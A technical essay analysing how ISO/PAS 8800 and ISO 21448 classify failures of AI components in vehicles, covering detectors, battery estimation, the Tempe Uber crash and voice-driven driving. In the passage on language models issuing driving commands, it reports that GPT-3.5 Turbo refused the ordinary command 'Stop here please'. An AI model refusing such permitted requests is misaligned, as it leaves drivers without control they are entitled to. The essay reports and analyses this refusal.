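The scope of ISO/PAS 8800 lists three sources of undesired behaviour in AI elements: output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors. In the emergency brake, a low score from a correctly running network is an output insufficiency. A bug in the code that runs the network causes a systematic error, and a flipped bit in the chip that stores the network's parameters causes a random hardware error.

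Mickle and Nelson, in *Navigating AI Safety with ISO 8800*, a webinar by a software vendor and a safety consultancy, report that ISO/PAS 8800 defines AI safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from AI errors, whether caused by faults or functional insufficiencies. AI safety therefore combines SOTIF, which by definition covers only functional insufficiencies, with functional safety, which covers only malfunctions, and applies both to AI systems. Harm has the same meaning as in ISO 26262, although "AI safety" elsewhere often includes ethics and long-term risks.

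### From the trigger to the error

Clause 6.7.1 of ISO/PAS 8800 describes the cause-and-effect chain behind AI errors. *Output Type Before Quality* (2026), a paper on methods for explaining the decisions of driving systems, quotes the clause's central statement that an AI triggering condition "activates a fault or a functional insufficiency, resulting in an AI error". One component's error can then propagate through the AI system.

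Unlike in ISO 21448, a triggering condition in this chain can activate a fault as well as an insufficiency. Suppose a bug in the code that runs the network cuts off the left edge of every image taken in night mode, so the detector misses a pedestrian entering from the left. Darkness is the trigger, the bug is the fault and the miss is the AI error. If the code were correct but the network had learned from too few night-time images, darkness could trigger the same miss by activating an insufficiency. A team can therefore record the trigger and the error before it knows which document governs the cause.

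Clause 6.7.3 classifies errors by their impact on safety. The distinction is necessary because a neural network produces many errors and most of them do no harm. Abbaspour and colleagues describe one aim of the safety analysis as detecting faults and AI errors that could compromise the AI safety requirements. Some errors of the pedestrian detector differ greatly on this point:

| AI error | Possible effect in the emergency brake |
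|---|---|
| The detector misses the woman in one image and finds her in the next. | The car brakes in time. |
| The detector misses her in 21 images in a row. | The car hits her. |
| The detector reports a litter bin far from the road as a person. | The controller ignores it, because the bin is not in the lane. |
| The detector reports a shadow in the lane as a person in several images. | The car brakes hard without cause. |

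Impact and cause are separate properties of an error. The same gap in the training data can cause a harmless miss at one time and a fatal one at another. The team uses the impact to judge how urgent the problem is and the cause to decide what to repair.

### The root causes and where each one leads

Clause 6.7.2 groups the origins of AI errors into root cause classes. Mickle and Nelson trace the functional insufficiencies of an AI model to three origins and give the clause that deals with each: requirements (Clause 9), design (Clause 10) and data (Clause 11). Skoglund and colleagues arrive at the same three when they describe how engineers analyse a failed test. Faults in hardware and conventional software complete the list, and ISO 26262 deals with those. The woman in the dark coat could be missed for any of these reasons:

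| Origin of the miss | In the emergency brake | Where the team goes | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Nobody required the detector to find people on wet roads beyond 30 m. | Clause 9 | A corrected requirement |
| Design | The network shrinks each image so much that a distant person covers too few pixels. | Clause 10 | A different architecture or a second sensor |
| Data | The training set contains few dark coats in the rain. | Clause 11 | More images of this kind |
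| Software or hardware fault | A memory error changes one of the network's parameters. | ISO 26262, tailored | Error-correcting memory |

Mickle and Nelson call a functional insufficiency of a model a "systematic safety-related error". The wording is loose, since the insufficiency comes before the error in the chain of Clause 6.7.1. But "systematic" fits, because every car in the series has the same weakness.

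#### Requirements

Clause 9 covers how to derive AI safety requirements. Mickle and Nelson show why a requirement for the whole vehicle can rarely be applied directly to a network. Suppose the detector must miss a nearby pedestrian in two consecutive images less than once per million hours. Nobody can calculate this rate from the network, so the team replaces it with two requirements that it can check. First, the detector must complete a stated number of hours without such a pair of misses, which would be about 3 million hours for 95% confidence. Second, the team must show that the tests included sufficiently different types of pedestrians, because 3 million hours with the same few pedestrians would prove little.

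Abbaspour and colleagues derive requirements for software that decides whether a car with hands-off driving is inside its ODD, and one of them shows how a requirement can go wrong. The software must be right at least 99% of the time in normal day and night driving, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. It must also calculate a confidence score at least five times a second. If it makes a classification each time, it makes 180,000 in ten hours, and 99% accuracy allows 1,800 errors. The limit of one error is 1,800 times stricter. A team that tested only the percentage could approve software that violates the hourly limit, and neither more data nor a better network would remove the contradiction from the requirement.

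Annex D of ISO/PAS 8800 lists properties that can lead to further requirements. According to Mickle and Nelson, they include robustness, generalisation, predictability and explainability. The annex assigns some of them to the model and others to the development process or the organisation.

#### Design and data

Under Clause 10, developers choose the AI technology and the measures that make it safe enough. They must justify that the technology can fulfil the requirements, and must plan for the insufficiencies that remain after release. Clause 11 covers a dataset from its requirements to its maintenance. It includes a safety analysis, in which the team looks for shortcomings in the data, what causes them and whether they could violate a safety requirement. This analysis should reveal a shortage of examples of dark coats in the rain before anyone trains a network.

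#### Faults

For faults in AI elements, ISO/PAS 8800 tailors ISO 26262, and Annex C analyses where the older standard and machine learning do not match. In the August 2024 draft, ISO listed the tailored parts as Part 4 (system development), Part 6 (software development) and Part 8 (supporting processes). The published edition refers to the whole series. Identifying the software units to test in a neural network takes some thought, because the network does not consist of functions that a programmer wrote one by one. Annex F covers how to find these units.

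#### Finding the right class

Clause 13 covers the safety analysis that connects errors to their causes. *Output Type Before Quality* cites Clause 13.3.3 as the binding requirement to identify AI errors, faults and functional insufficiencies. According to Skoglund and colleagues, after a failed test engineers usually estimate the impact on safety, then look for the root cause, and then choose measures to prevent, detect or control it.

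Finding the root cause requires experiments. In the retraining experiment with the dummy in a dark coat, the additional images cut the misses from 24 to 7 in 200 approaches, so the training data was the main cause. To test the design, the team could train a network with twice the image resolution on the old images. If it still missed the dummy in 21 approaches, low resolution alone would explain little. But if more images and higher resolution together eliminated the remaining 7 misses, while more images alone did not, those misses would have two root causes and would belong in both Clause 10 and Clause 11.

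Explanation software takes less work, but it can mislead. A common type ranks the features of an input by how much they influenced the network's output. *Output Type Before Quality* argues that such a ranking is the wrong kind of result for a cause-and-effect chain, because a feature can be influential without causing the error. On its scale, the best causal method scored 62% higher than the best non-causal one for identifying hazards, and 50% higher for investigating incidents and for managing data. These scores come from a rubric derived from the standards, and only three of the six methods were tested in practice. In that test, the fitted causal model contained no significant path for four of seven kinds of disturbance, and attempts to learn the diagnosis from signals further down the chain did no better than chance, at about 30%.

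### The scheme applied to traffic signs

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), written for BSI, applies the framework to a detector that finds traffic signs in camera images. The example covers only functional insufficiencies. Hawkins assumes that other work deals with random hardware failures and systematic faults in the platform that runs the network.

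An analysis of the vehicle sets a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. Hawkins derives three requirements for the detector from it:

- The detector finds stop signs on the car's path in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 m.
- Where there is no stop sign, the probability that the detector reports none is more than 99% per frame.
- The detector locates signs to within 1.2 m.

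The frame-based wording leaves room for dangerous errors. A detector that always misses one stop sign in 20 and always recognises the others can meet the 95% requirement. At ten images a second, the limit on false alarms allows up to one false alarm every ten seconds, so the rest of the car has to filter them out.

Hawkins then combines the three requirements into one measure, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. Precision is the proportion of reported signs that are real, and recall is the proportion of real signs that the detector reports. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. A detector that finds 90% of the signs without a false alarm, but cannot find the other 10% at any confidence threshold, has an average precision of 0.90. It meets the combined requirement but violates the requirement to find stop signs in 95% of frames. Hawkins states that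 developers must justify the 0.90 threshold against the three original requirements. If they fail to, the resulting misses have a requirements-related cause and belong in Clause 9.

The car is meant for British roads, but its data, roughly 52,000 images covering 43 classes of sign, come from Germany. Hawkins removes the signs that do not apply in Britain, but this does not add the British signs missing from the German images. Germans also drive on the right, so most signs appear on the opposite side of the image from where they would in Britain.

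Another data requirement asks for samples of every viable combination of six features: rain, fog, glare angle, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. The listed levels give 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. Covering all of them for each of the 43 classes would take 74,304 images, more than the whole collection contains, although some combinations cannot occur in reality. Hawkins finds too few images with heavy rain and adds artificial ones. Simple mathematical models produce the fog, and generative AI produces the glare and rain. Unrealistic artificial rain would itself be a dataset insufficiency, so people check random samples.

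In the design phase, Hawkins starts with a network from an automated truck because retraining an existing network costs less than starting afresh, and he considers the two vehicles' driving scenes similar enough. If the network handled signs badly because a truck's camera is mounted higher, the choice of starting network would be a design-related cause, and the team would have to reconsider it under Clause 10.

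Verification uses images collected by people who did not develop the detector, including difficult combinations such as fog with a partly hidden sign in low light. In a test with artificial haze, the selected model kept its average precision at 0.90 up to a haze strength of 0.5. The team need not repair the detector for stronger haze, but ISO/PAS 8800 requires the team to report to the vehicle's developers when the AI system meets its safety requirements in only part of its input space. The developers might then restrict the function to lighter fog.

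Hawkins presents a single iteration, and the published example includes no failed test traced to its root cause. It therefore shows how the clauses fit together, but not how reliably a team can assign a real miss to a particular clause.

### Battery charge without ISO 21448

The case study by Skoglund and colleagues concerns a network that estimates the state of charge of an electric car's battery, the percentage of its capacity that remains. The network uses voltage, current and temperature readings. This function does not require the car to understand its surroundings, so ISO 21448 does not apply and the study uses only ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800. ISO gives a similar example, an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise engine performance. Functional insufficiencies of an AI model can therefore affect safety even in functions outside the scope of ISO 21448.

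The impact of an error depends on its direction. If the battery is full but the network estimates 80%, the charger may overcharge it, which can cause overheating and, in extreme cases, a self-sustaining thermal runaway. If the battery is at 80% but the network estimates 100%, charging stops early and the driver loses some range. Skoglund and colleagues therefore pay particular attention to underestimates, which they associate with the most severe hazard, gas escaping from the battery into the passenger compartment.

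A "safety cage" around the network is a simple monitor without AI that can block the network's output based on voltage and temperature. Engineers can develop the monitor under ISO 26262 and apply ISO/PAS 8800 to the network. The monitor relieves the network of safety requirements only if it can intervene in every one of the network's failure modes. Otherwise, the network must still meet some of those requirements.

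The experiment tests how errors in the readings affect the estimate. Skoglund and colleagues held one bit at a time of the 64-bit readings, from bit 3 to bit 64, at 0 or 1 for a whole discharge. Bits 2 to 12 hold the exponent, so they are the most sensitive. The software first scales every reading to between 0 and 1. For a value between 0.5 and 1, bit 12 is 0, and forcing it to 1 doubles the value, so 0.9 becomes 1.8. For a value between 0.25 and 0.5, forcing bit 11 to 1 quadruples it. Forcing bit 3 to 0 reduces any of these values to practically zero.

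Errors in voltage affected the estimate most, followed by errors in current and temperature. Forcing bits to 0 changed the temperature data more than the other inputs, but the changes to temperature affected the estimate least. The network evidently gives temperature little weight, and Skoglund and colleagues conclude that engineers cannot easily predict its behaviour from the inputs alone.

A bit stuck because of a defective sensor is a hardware fault under ISO 26262. The network's robustness, which ISO/PAS 8800 covers, determines how far its estimate then deviates. A single test therefore provides evidence for both documents.

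Skoglund and colleagues name two concerns specific to AI, the quality of the training data and whether the data remain valid over time, for instance as operating conditions change. Their experiment addresses neither. The training data also contain only six mixed discharge cycles, although overcharging occurs during charging. Skoglund and colleagues believe the results illustrate charging as well, but under ISO/PAS 8800 the missing charging data would be a dataset insufficiency. They have not yet tested whether the monitor works.

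### New causes and new names

Several terms in ISO/PAS 8800 have close relatives in ISO 21448. Compared side by side, they match only roughly:

| ISO 21448 | ISO/PAS 8800 | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain | Semantic input space | Mostly a new name; Hawkins defines this space with an ODD specification. |
| No separate term | Syntactic input space | New: the format and properties of the data, such as image resolution |
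| Triggering condition | AI triggering condition | Can also activate a fault |
| Specification insufficiency | Requirements-related cause | Largely a new name |
| Performance insufficiency | Data-related or design-related cause | New: the reason for the technical shortfall |

The last row is the main addition. Under ISO 21448, a detector that finds 93 pedestrians when it should find 99 has a performance insufficiency, and the standard doesn't classify the error further. ISO/PAS 8800 requires the team to ask whether the six misses come from the images or the network. Delseny and colleagues had already separated the error caused by a limited sample of images from the errors caused by the choice of network and the training procedure. ISO/PAS 8800 requires teams to make such distinctions, document the work, and trace each dataset requirement to a safety requirement.

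Some cases remain doubtful under the new classes. A training set also defines what a pedestrian looks like to the network, so a missing animal in the data can look like a gap in either the specification or the data.

### Criticisms and gaps

In the introduction to ISO/PAS 8800, ISO says it considers detailed requirements for an acceptably low risk impossible, because applications of AI vary so widely and the technology changes so quickly. It asks each project to build its own safety argument instead. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) criticises the resulting document for specifying what a team must achieve but not how to verify, quantify and trace it. The traffic-sign example supports this criticism, since the threshold of 0.90 and the limits of 95% and 99% come from Hawkins, not from ISO/PAS 8800.

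The same paper claims that ISO/PAS 8800 requires generating synthetic edge cases, but the verification requirements that Hawkins quotes do not include this. They call for test cases derived by established methods, such as analysing requirements, equivalence classes of input and boundary values, or guessing errors from experience. Hawkins uses artificial images where real ones are unavailable.

Werling and colleagues object that ISO/PAS 8800 presupposes an error rate for the AI component, and they also question how much machine learning needs its own treatment. They found that their statistical methods largely apply to any technology. The main exceptions are problems such as overfitting, when a network learns its training images too closely. Their criticism concerns how a team measures failure. The team still needs to separate root causes that call for retraining a network from those that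 call for repairing a radar, even if the same formula describes how often each one fails.

Pavlitska and colleagues compare how several standards address five limitations of deep neural networks: lack of generalisation, efficiency, explainability, plausibility and robustness. They consider ISO/PAS 8800 the most comprehensive guidance on risks specific to machine learning, but conclude that the standards together do not fully cover these limitations. The comparison warrants some caution because it is brief and dates ISO/PAS 8800 to 2022, two years before its publication.

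The five limitations also do not match the root causes one-to-one. Lack of efficiency, which can make the car react too late, often comes from the design. Lack of generalisation can come from the data, the design or both. Lack of explainability can prevent engineers from finding out why the car missed a pedestrian, but does not by itself cause the miss.

Pavlitska and colleagues propose assessing the limitations with the hazard analysis of ISO 26262 and the threat analysis of ISO/SAE 21434, so that one workflow covers both accidents and attacks. The hazard analysis yields a safety goal for each limitation. The goal for generalisation is reliable detection in diverse and previously unseen scenarios. This is as broad as the requirement to "detect a pedestrian in the road", which Burton considers superficial, and a team would still need Clause 9 to make it testable.

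The scheme is even harder to apply to language models in vehicles, and *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete for them.

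## When a failure fits both classes

Engineers classify a functional insufficiency by asking whether an element met its specification and whether that specification was adequate. They can usually answer both questions for a brake or a camera, but part of a trained network's specification may exist only as examples, so two careful teams can put the same failure into different classes.

### An animal missing from the training data

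*Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an article by the testing and certification company UL Solutions, describes a training set that lacks a kind of animal because of an insufficient specification. When such an animal stands on the road, the model misses or misidentifies it. UL Solutions treats the animal's presence as the triggering condition and the gap as a specification insufficiency.

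This is convincing if the animal was foreseeable. Wild boar live in European forests, so a list of what a car would meet on a forest road should have included them. The position paper *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) derives the classes that a dataset must contain from this kind of list. Reviewers can then notice that boar are missing without running the network.

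The car has to avoid every large obstacle, and a driver who has never seen a boar will still brake for one. If the requirement is to report any obstacle over 30 cm tall, it covers boar without naming them. A network that learned deer and dogs but misses a boar has then failed to generalise, which is a performance insufficiency. Adding pictures of boar to the training data would solve the problem for boar but not for other unlisted animals.

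The project's records can often decide the matter:

| What the records show | Class |
|---|---|
| The requirements list deer and dogs only. | Specification insufficiency |
| The requirements cover every obstacle over 30 cm. | Performance insufficiency |
| The list includes boar, but the team forgot to collect the images. | Closer to a systematic fault than to either class |
| The training set has 2,000 images of boar, and the detector still misses a fifth of them. | Performance insufficiency, if the requirement was stricter |

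UL Solutions' example belongs in the first row because the company attributes the gap to the specification. The same classification does not apply to every missing animal.

A training set can also contain too few examples of one variety within a class that the developers did include. Koopman and Widen give the example of too few people in yellow clothing. The network might then fail to recognise a construction worker directing traffic, or even fail to recognise the worker as a person. The requirement to find people covers people in yellow, so this looks like a performance insufficiency. But the specification could have required images of people in yellow, and omitting that requirement would then be a specification insufficiency. The classification depends on how detailed the requirements are, and no list could name every colour of clothing.

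### Training data in place of a specification

Burton writes that machine learning uses training data instead of a detailed specification of the required behaviour. He considers it infeasible to specify the correct output for every input, except in the most trivial applications. Similarly, ISO/PAS 8800, as quoted by Nolte and colleagues, defines an AI model as generating an inference or prediction "without being completely defined by human knowledge".

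If the training data are the specification, every gap in them is a specification insufficiency. ISO 21448 expressly includes incomplete specifications, so almost any missed detection would qualify. This argument is consistent, but it would limit performance insufficiencies to failures on images much like those the detector had learned from.

Burton avoids the problem by specifying limits on the network's behaviour rather than its outputs. Besides distances, occlusion and consecutive errors, the limits can cover:

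- how often the network may be wrong, and how evenly its errors must be spread over different kinds of input;
- how little its output may change when the light changes or the sensor adds noise;
- how well its confidence must match its accuracy, so that about 80% of the detections with a score of 0.8 are correct.

Such a specification can be adequate without being complete. Burton says a team must also argue that the limits themselves have no significant specification insufficiencies, but he does not develop that argument.

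#### Labelling rules

Annotation guidelines are also a specification. Suppose annotators for an emergency braking system follow a rule to draw no box around a person who is less than one third visible. A child whose head and shoulders appear behind a parked car gets no box, so the network learns to report nothing there. The test labels follow the same rule, so the detector passes. The specification is at fault because the network learned to reproduce its labels correctly. Adding more images labeled under the same rule would reinforce the mistake.

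Labels can also contradict each other. Suppose 70% of labellers mark a person pushing a bicycle as a pedestrian and 30% as a cyclist. If nothing in the images explains the difference, a well-calibrated network gives such people a pedestrian score of about 0.7. With a threshold of 0.75, the detector discards them, although every labeller saw a person. A larger network would not fix this, because someone has to decide what the label should be.

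Nolte and colleagues describe a similar problem in a hypothetical case study. An automated car passes a row of parked vehicles as a pedestrian is about to step out between two of them. The car cannot correctly predict the behaviour of hidden pedestrians. The researchers attribute this to a specification that never mentioned occluded areas where pedestrians could be. If learned models handle perception and decision-making, the correction becomes a requirement that the data contain labelled occluded areas.

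The case study names the symptom and its origin separately, calling the car's inability a functional insufficiency and the missing specification the "corresponding" specification insufficiency. In ISO 21448, however, a specification insufficiency is one kind of functional insufficiency.

### A collision within the permitted miss rate

Suppose an emergency brake's detector has to find 95% of pedestrians in time, and the radar is supposed to catch most of the others. Tests confirm that the detector meets its 95% target. A year later, a car hits a man whom both the detector and the radar missed.

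If the requirement was adequate, then under the sorting test the detector has no functional insufficiency. This is defensible because an acceptance criterion allows some risk, so a fleet that meets it will still have some collisions. If every such collision proved an insufficiency, the standard would in effect require zero risk.

However, ISO's definition of a performance insufficiency does not refer to a requirement. The detector has a technical limit that contributed to the collision, so the definition, read literally, applies even if the detector met its target. The definition and the sorting test agree only if "insufficiency" means a limit that makes the risk unreasonable, as it does in the definition of SOTIF.

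The 95% detection target may also be the wrong kind of requirement. Suppose the detector misses 500 of 10,000 pedestrians, including 400 of the 600 wheelchair users. It meets the target while missing 67% of wheelchair users and only about 1% of everyone else. Burton suggests limiting how unevenly errors are distributed. The specification had no such limit, so this is a specification insufficiency. A team might also call the high miss rate for wheelchair users a performance insufficiency, but it would first have to set a requirement for that group to measure the shortfall.

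A single collision rarely shows which explanation is right. If the acceptance criterion implies two such collisions a year across the fleet, three or more would occur by chance in about one year in three, and seven or more in fewer than one year in 200. After seven, the team should check whether the detector finds fewer than 95% of pedestrians on real roads, which would be a performance insufficiency, and whether the radar misses the same people as the camera, in which case a 95% detection rate was never sufficient.

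### Misses that nobody can describe

ISO 21448 defines both kinds of insufficiency by what happens when a triggering condition activates them, so a miss without a recognisable trigger seems to belong to neither. Burton equates triggering conditions with "certain inputs", which allows the image itself to be the trigger. This satisfies the definition but helps engineers very little, because they cannot request more examples of a condition they cannot describe, and cannot exclude it from the ODD.

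When a detector misses a pedestrian, the natural default is to classify the failure as a performance insufficiency, because the requirement to find pedestrians already covered that person and no one can write a more specific requirement for an unknown condition. But a team can limit how much a detector's output may change under small disturbances without naming each one. If the detector loses a pedestrian when the image shifts by one pixel, and nobody had set such a limit, the specification also has a gap.

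Comparing several copies of the detector trained on the same data can narrow down the cause of a miss. If only one copy misses a woman, the miss comes from its training run and is a performance insufficiency of that copy. If all of them miss her, the labels, the images, the network design and the requirements remain possible causes.

Recording the cause of a miss as unknown is better than guessing. An unexplained miss still counts towards the measured miss rate. If the team wrongly records the cause as "dark clothing", it will collect images of dark coats and may close the case when they arrive.

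### Leaving the ODD unnoticed

The emergency brake's ODD excludes fog. On a clear evening a car enters a fog bank, the function stays active, and the detector misses a cyclist who has dismounted. The detector was not required to work in fog, so by the sorting test it has no functional insufficiency. The error was that the car kept operating as if it were still inside its ODD.

Koopman and Widen argue that an automated vehicle must enforce its own ODD limits, including when a foreseen condition arrives without warning, such as torrential rain on a day with a sunny forecast.

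If no one required the car to recognise fog, the car has a specification insufficiency at vehicle level. If it was required to recognise fog within two seconds and the software takes ten, the car has a performance insufficiency. But fog recognition may also be learned. If the labellers marked thin mist as clear air, the network follows a bad specification that exists only in its training data. Adding a learned fog monitor can therefore move the ambiguity to the monitor without resolving it.

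Conditions outside the ODD that nobody foresaw are harder to classify. Koopman and Widen suggest that a network might see the yellow tape around an emergency scene as a harmless strip of plastic instead of a sign to keep out. In that case, the ODD description would have left out the tape, and the network would also have failed to recognize that the situation was unfamiliar. A more careful ODD description would help with tape but not with other unforeseen conditions.

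A US investigation examined a driver-assistance system whose cars had collided with emergency vehicles. It covered at least 14 crashes, 15 injuries and one death. The eventual recall concerned a pattern of the system doing too little to enforce its ODD and keep drivers attentive, rather than a single reproducible defect. Both weaknesses concern what the car was supposed to enforce, so a specification insufficiency fits better than a weak sensor.

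### The Tempe collision

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle with an automated driving system developed by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), records second by second how the software classified her.

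The road was dry and had street lighting. The car was travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h), the maximum that Uber allowed in its tests there, and the system reported no sensor or system failure. The hazard therefore arose without a fault and inside the ODD. ISO 21448 covers series-production vehicles, and its 2019 forerunner had not yet been published, so the standard's terms apply here only by analogy and in hindsight.

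| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
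| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions and treated it as new, so it kept losing the evidence that the pedestrian was walking steadily across the road. It also assigned typical goals to some classes, such as assuming that a bicycle in a lane would probably follow the lane. An object classified as "other" had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary. A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no assigned goal either, but the software could predict a crossing from her movement if it consistently classified her as a pedestrian.

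The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. By design, it then withheld braking for one second, because Uber feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After that second, the system could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits. The design did not allow full braking just to soften an impact, so the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph (63 km/h).

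The limits were 7 m/s² for braking and 5 m/s³ for how fast the braking could build up. From 20 m/s (72 km/h), the car needed about 42 m to stop within them, a distance it would cover in roughly 2.1 seconds at that speed. A correct prediction 2.5 seconds before impact, when about 48 m remained, could have prevented the collision. A correct prediction at 1.5 seconds, with 28 m left, came too late for a full stop.

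#### A design gap or a perception failure

Two weeks before the final report, Fortune (2019) summarised the investigators' documents by writing that the car "wasn't programmed to recognize and react to jaywalkers". On this reading, the crash came from a specification insufficiency. The evidence for this is strong, because Uber knew about the behaviour that its software left out. The NTSB found that Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, that its test operators routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, and that Uber trained them for such encounters.

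But the missing goal does not explain the crash by itself. The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, so a new rule for pedestrians would not have applied to her. If it had consistently classified her as one, it might have predicted her crossing even under the old rules. Both conclusions are inferences from the NTSB's description of the design, but they fit its analysis. The NTSB attributed the wrong prediction to three factors together: the software could not identify her, it discarded her tracking history, and it did not include crossing outside a crosswalk as a possible goal.

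The NTSB is less consistent about why the software could not identify her. In the factual part of the report, it attributes the misclassification to her position away from a crosswalk and to a design that did not consider such pedestrians, which suggests a specification insufficiency. In the analysis, it writes that the system could detect and identify pedestrians, and calls object identification challenging for any automated driving system, which suggests a performance insufficiency. One way to decide would be to replay the same person and bicycle at a crosswalk and see whether the classification became stable.

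Listing each contribution separately is more informative than choosing one class for the whole crash:

| Contribution | Class | Uber's change after the crash |
|---|---|---|
| The software never recognised a pedestrian. | Probably performance insufficiency | Newer software recognised her in a simulation. |
| It discarded her earlier positions. | Specification insufficiency | It keeps them when the classification changes. |
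| It assigned no goal of crossing. | Specification insufficiency | It can assign that goal anywhere on the road. |
| It withheld braking and would not brake hard to soften an impact. | Specification insufficiency | It brakes at once, even if it cannot avoid the collision. |
| Volvo's own emergency braking was off. | Specification insufficiency of the vehicle | Volvo's system stays on. |

In Uber's simulation, a September 2018 version of the software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, began braking more than 4 seconds before it and avoided the collision. Several changes took effect together, so the simulation does not show how much each one contributed. Volvo simulated its own braking system with ideal sensors and 20 variations of her movement. The car avoided the collision in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. An independent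 safety layer could have compensated for either kind of insufficiency, making the dispute over classes much less important.

The NTSB named the probable cause as the test operator's failure to monitor the road while her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators among the contributing factors. In ISO's terms, her inattention resembles indirect misuse, because it left nobody to correct the car's behaviour but did not cause that behaviour. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to react.

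### Driving models without separate elements

The Tempe record exists because the software had separate steps for classifying an object, predicting its path and planning a manoeuvre. In an end-to-end driving model, one network turns camera images into a course or driving commands, so there may be no pedestrian detector with a required detection rate. Unless developers add readable intermediate outputs, an investigator would have the images and the steering but no entry reading "bicycle" 2.6 seconds before impact.

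The sorting test can then be applied only to the whole model. The scope of ISO 21448 assigns performance insufficiencies to elements, and the model is an element even though it does nearly all the driving. A team can say that the model failed to stop for a pedestrian, but that describes the failure without identifying its cause.

A collection of recorded human driving is often the nearest thing to a detailed specification. Suppose the drivers roll through 300 of 1,000 stop signs, and the model learns to do the same. If the recordings are treated as the specification, the model meets it and the specification is at fault. If the specification is the traffic law, which the manufacturer also requires the car to obey, then it is sound and the model falls short of it. Each account is correct for the specification it uses. Either way, the remedy is probably to remove the rolling stops from the data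 and then test whether the model obeys the law.

Nolte and colleagues propose an analysis that can start without considering the system's internal elements. Engineers describe the ODD, typical scenarios and the required behaviour, and derive hazards from them. For the row of parked vehicles, the hazardous behaviour is following the lane at a speed that leaves no time to brake. The safety goal is to prevent collisions with vulnerable road users. At this stage, the cause could still be an electronic failure, a weak sensor, an AI model or a specification.

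This method suits an end-to-end model because the model's behaviour can be observed even when its reasoning cannot. But Nolte and colleagues do not apply it to one. They cite a talk on the subject, and their own example assumes separate perception and decision-making. They also write that there is not yet a comprehensive way to connect behaviour with the needs of AI development. ISO/PAS 8800 does not fill this gap, since ISO states that it covers the principles of established kinds of machine learning, not the details of particular methods.

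### Language models that issue driving commands

A further problem with a language model is that the manufacturer may not have trained it. For *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, researchers from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover examined Talk2Drive, an open-source system for controlling a car by voice. A speech recogniser transcribes the driver's words, a language model selects a script, and the script operates the vehicle. The researchers tested the system with four language models, speaking 30 commands into a laptop microphone for each. With so few commands, the test can show that a failure is possible but not how common it is.

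Three of the models needed 1.8 to 3.7 seconds on average from the spoken command to the result. A car at 60 km/h travels 31 to 61 m in that time. With the fourth, the language-model step alone averaged 17.5 seconds. Newer models have replaced these, so the times are weak evidence about current ones. The researchers treat delay as a matter for ISO 21448. If the car must respond within half a second, the delay is a performance insufficiency. But the companies that trained the models set no such limit, since they did not design them to steer cars.

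When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not assist with the request. The researchers classify the refusal as a problem of value alignment. ISO/PAS 8800 uses this term for behaviour that matches human values and people's expectations of the system, and covers it in only a few short sections. Under ISO 21448, the refusal could be a specification insufficiency, because a better prompt might have required the model always to choose a command. It could also be a performance insufficiency, because the developers had trained the model to refuse some requests and a prompt may not reliably override that training.

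The team could separate these causes in a pedestrian detector by retraining it. A manufacturer that buys a closed language model controls neither the data nor the training. It can change the prompt and repeat the command, but if the model still refuses, the manufacturer cannot tell whether the data, the training method or an instruction from the provider is responsible.

The reference answers in the test were questionable too. The researchers compared the models with a simple keyword rule that mapped "Please speed up" to a left lane change. All four models chose the same manoeuvre, but the researchers note that speeding up first may sometimes be correct. A model can therefore agree perfectly with an inadequate specification.

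In another run, the recogniser returned empty text for "Slow down and move to the right lane", and Claude Opus 4.5 selected a lane change to the left. The recogniser had a performance insufficiency. The system also had a specification insufficiency, because it let the model choose a manoeuvre when the model had received no command. Engineers could correct the specification insufficiency with a line of ordinary code.

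### What the class decides

#### The remedy

If a team treats the missing boar as a performance insufficiency, it might add thousands of deer and dogs to the training set. The measured detection rate could rise from 95% to 97% with no boar in the training or test data. If the team treats it as a specification insufficiency, it adds boar to the list but may never ask how the detector handles other unfamiliar animals.

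Restricting the ODD works for either class and is often the quickest measure. The manufacturer could switch the function off on forest roads, which the car can identify from a map. A restriction requires a condition that someone can name and the car can recognise, so it does not help with misses that nobody can describe. Burton expects that many applications will need to restrict the scenarios or the function's availability to reach a convincing safety argument.

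#### The supply contract

When a manufacturer buys its detector from a supplier, the class assigned to a failure can determine who pays for the correction. The manufacturer would normally pay if its specification was inadequate, and the supplier if the detector failed to meet an adequate one. After a collision with a boar, the manufacturer therefore has a financial reason to argue that a competent detector generalises to large animals, and the supplier has one to argue that the specification did not require boar detection.

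Training data make it harder to divide responsibility between the manufacturer and the supplier. If the manufacturer supplied the labelled images, it also supplied the rule that left out half-hidden children. If the supplier wrote the labelling guide, it wrote part of the specification for its own product. A contract could name in advance who is responsible for the list of objects in the ODD, the labelling guide and the test set, which would leave the companies fewer of these questions to dispute after an accident.

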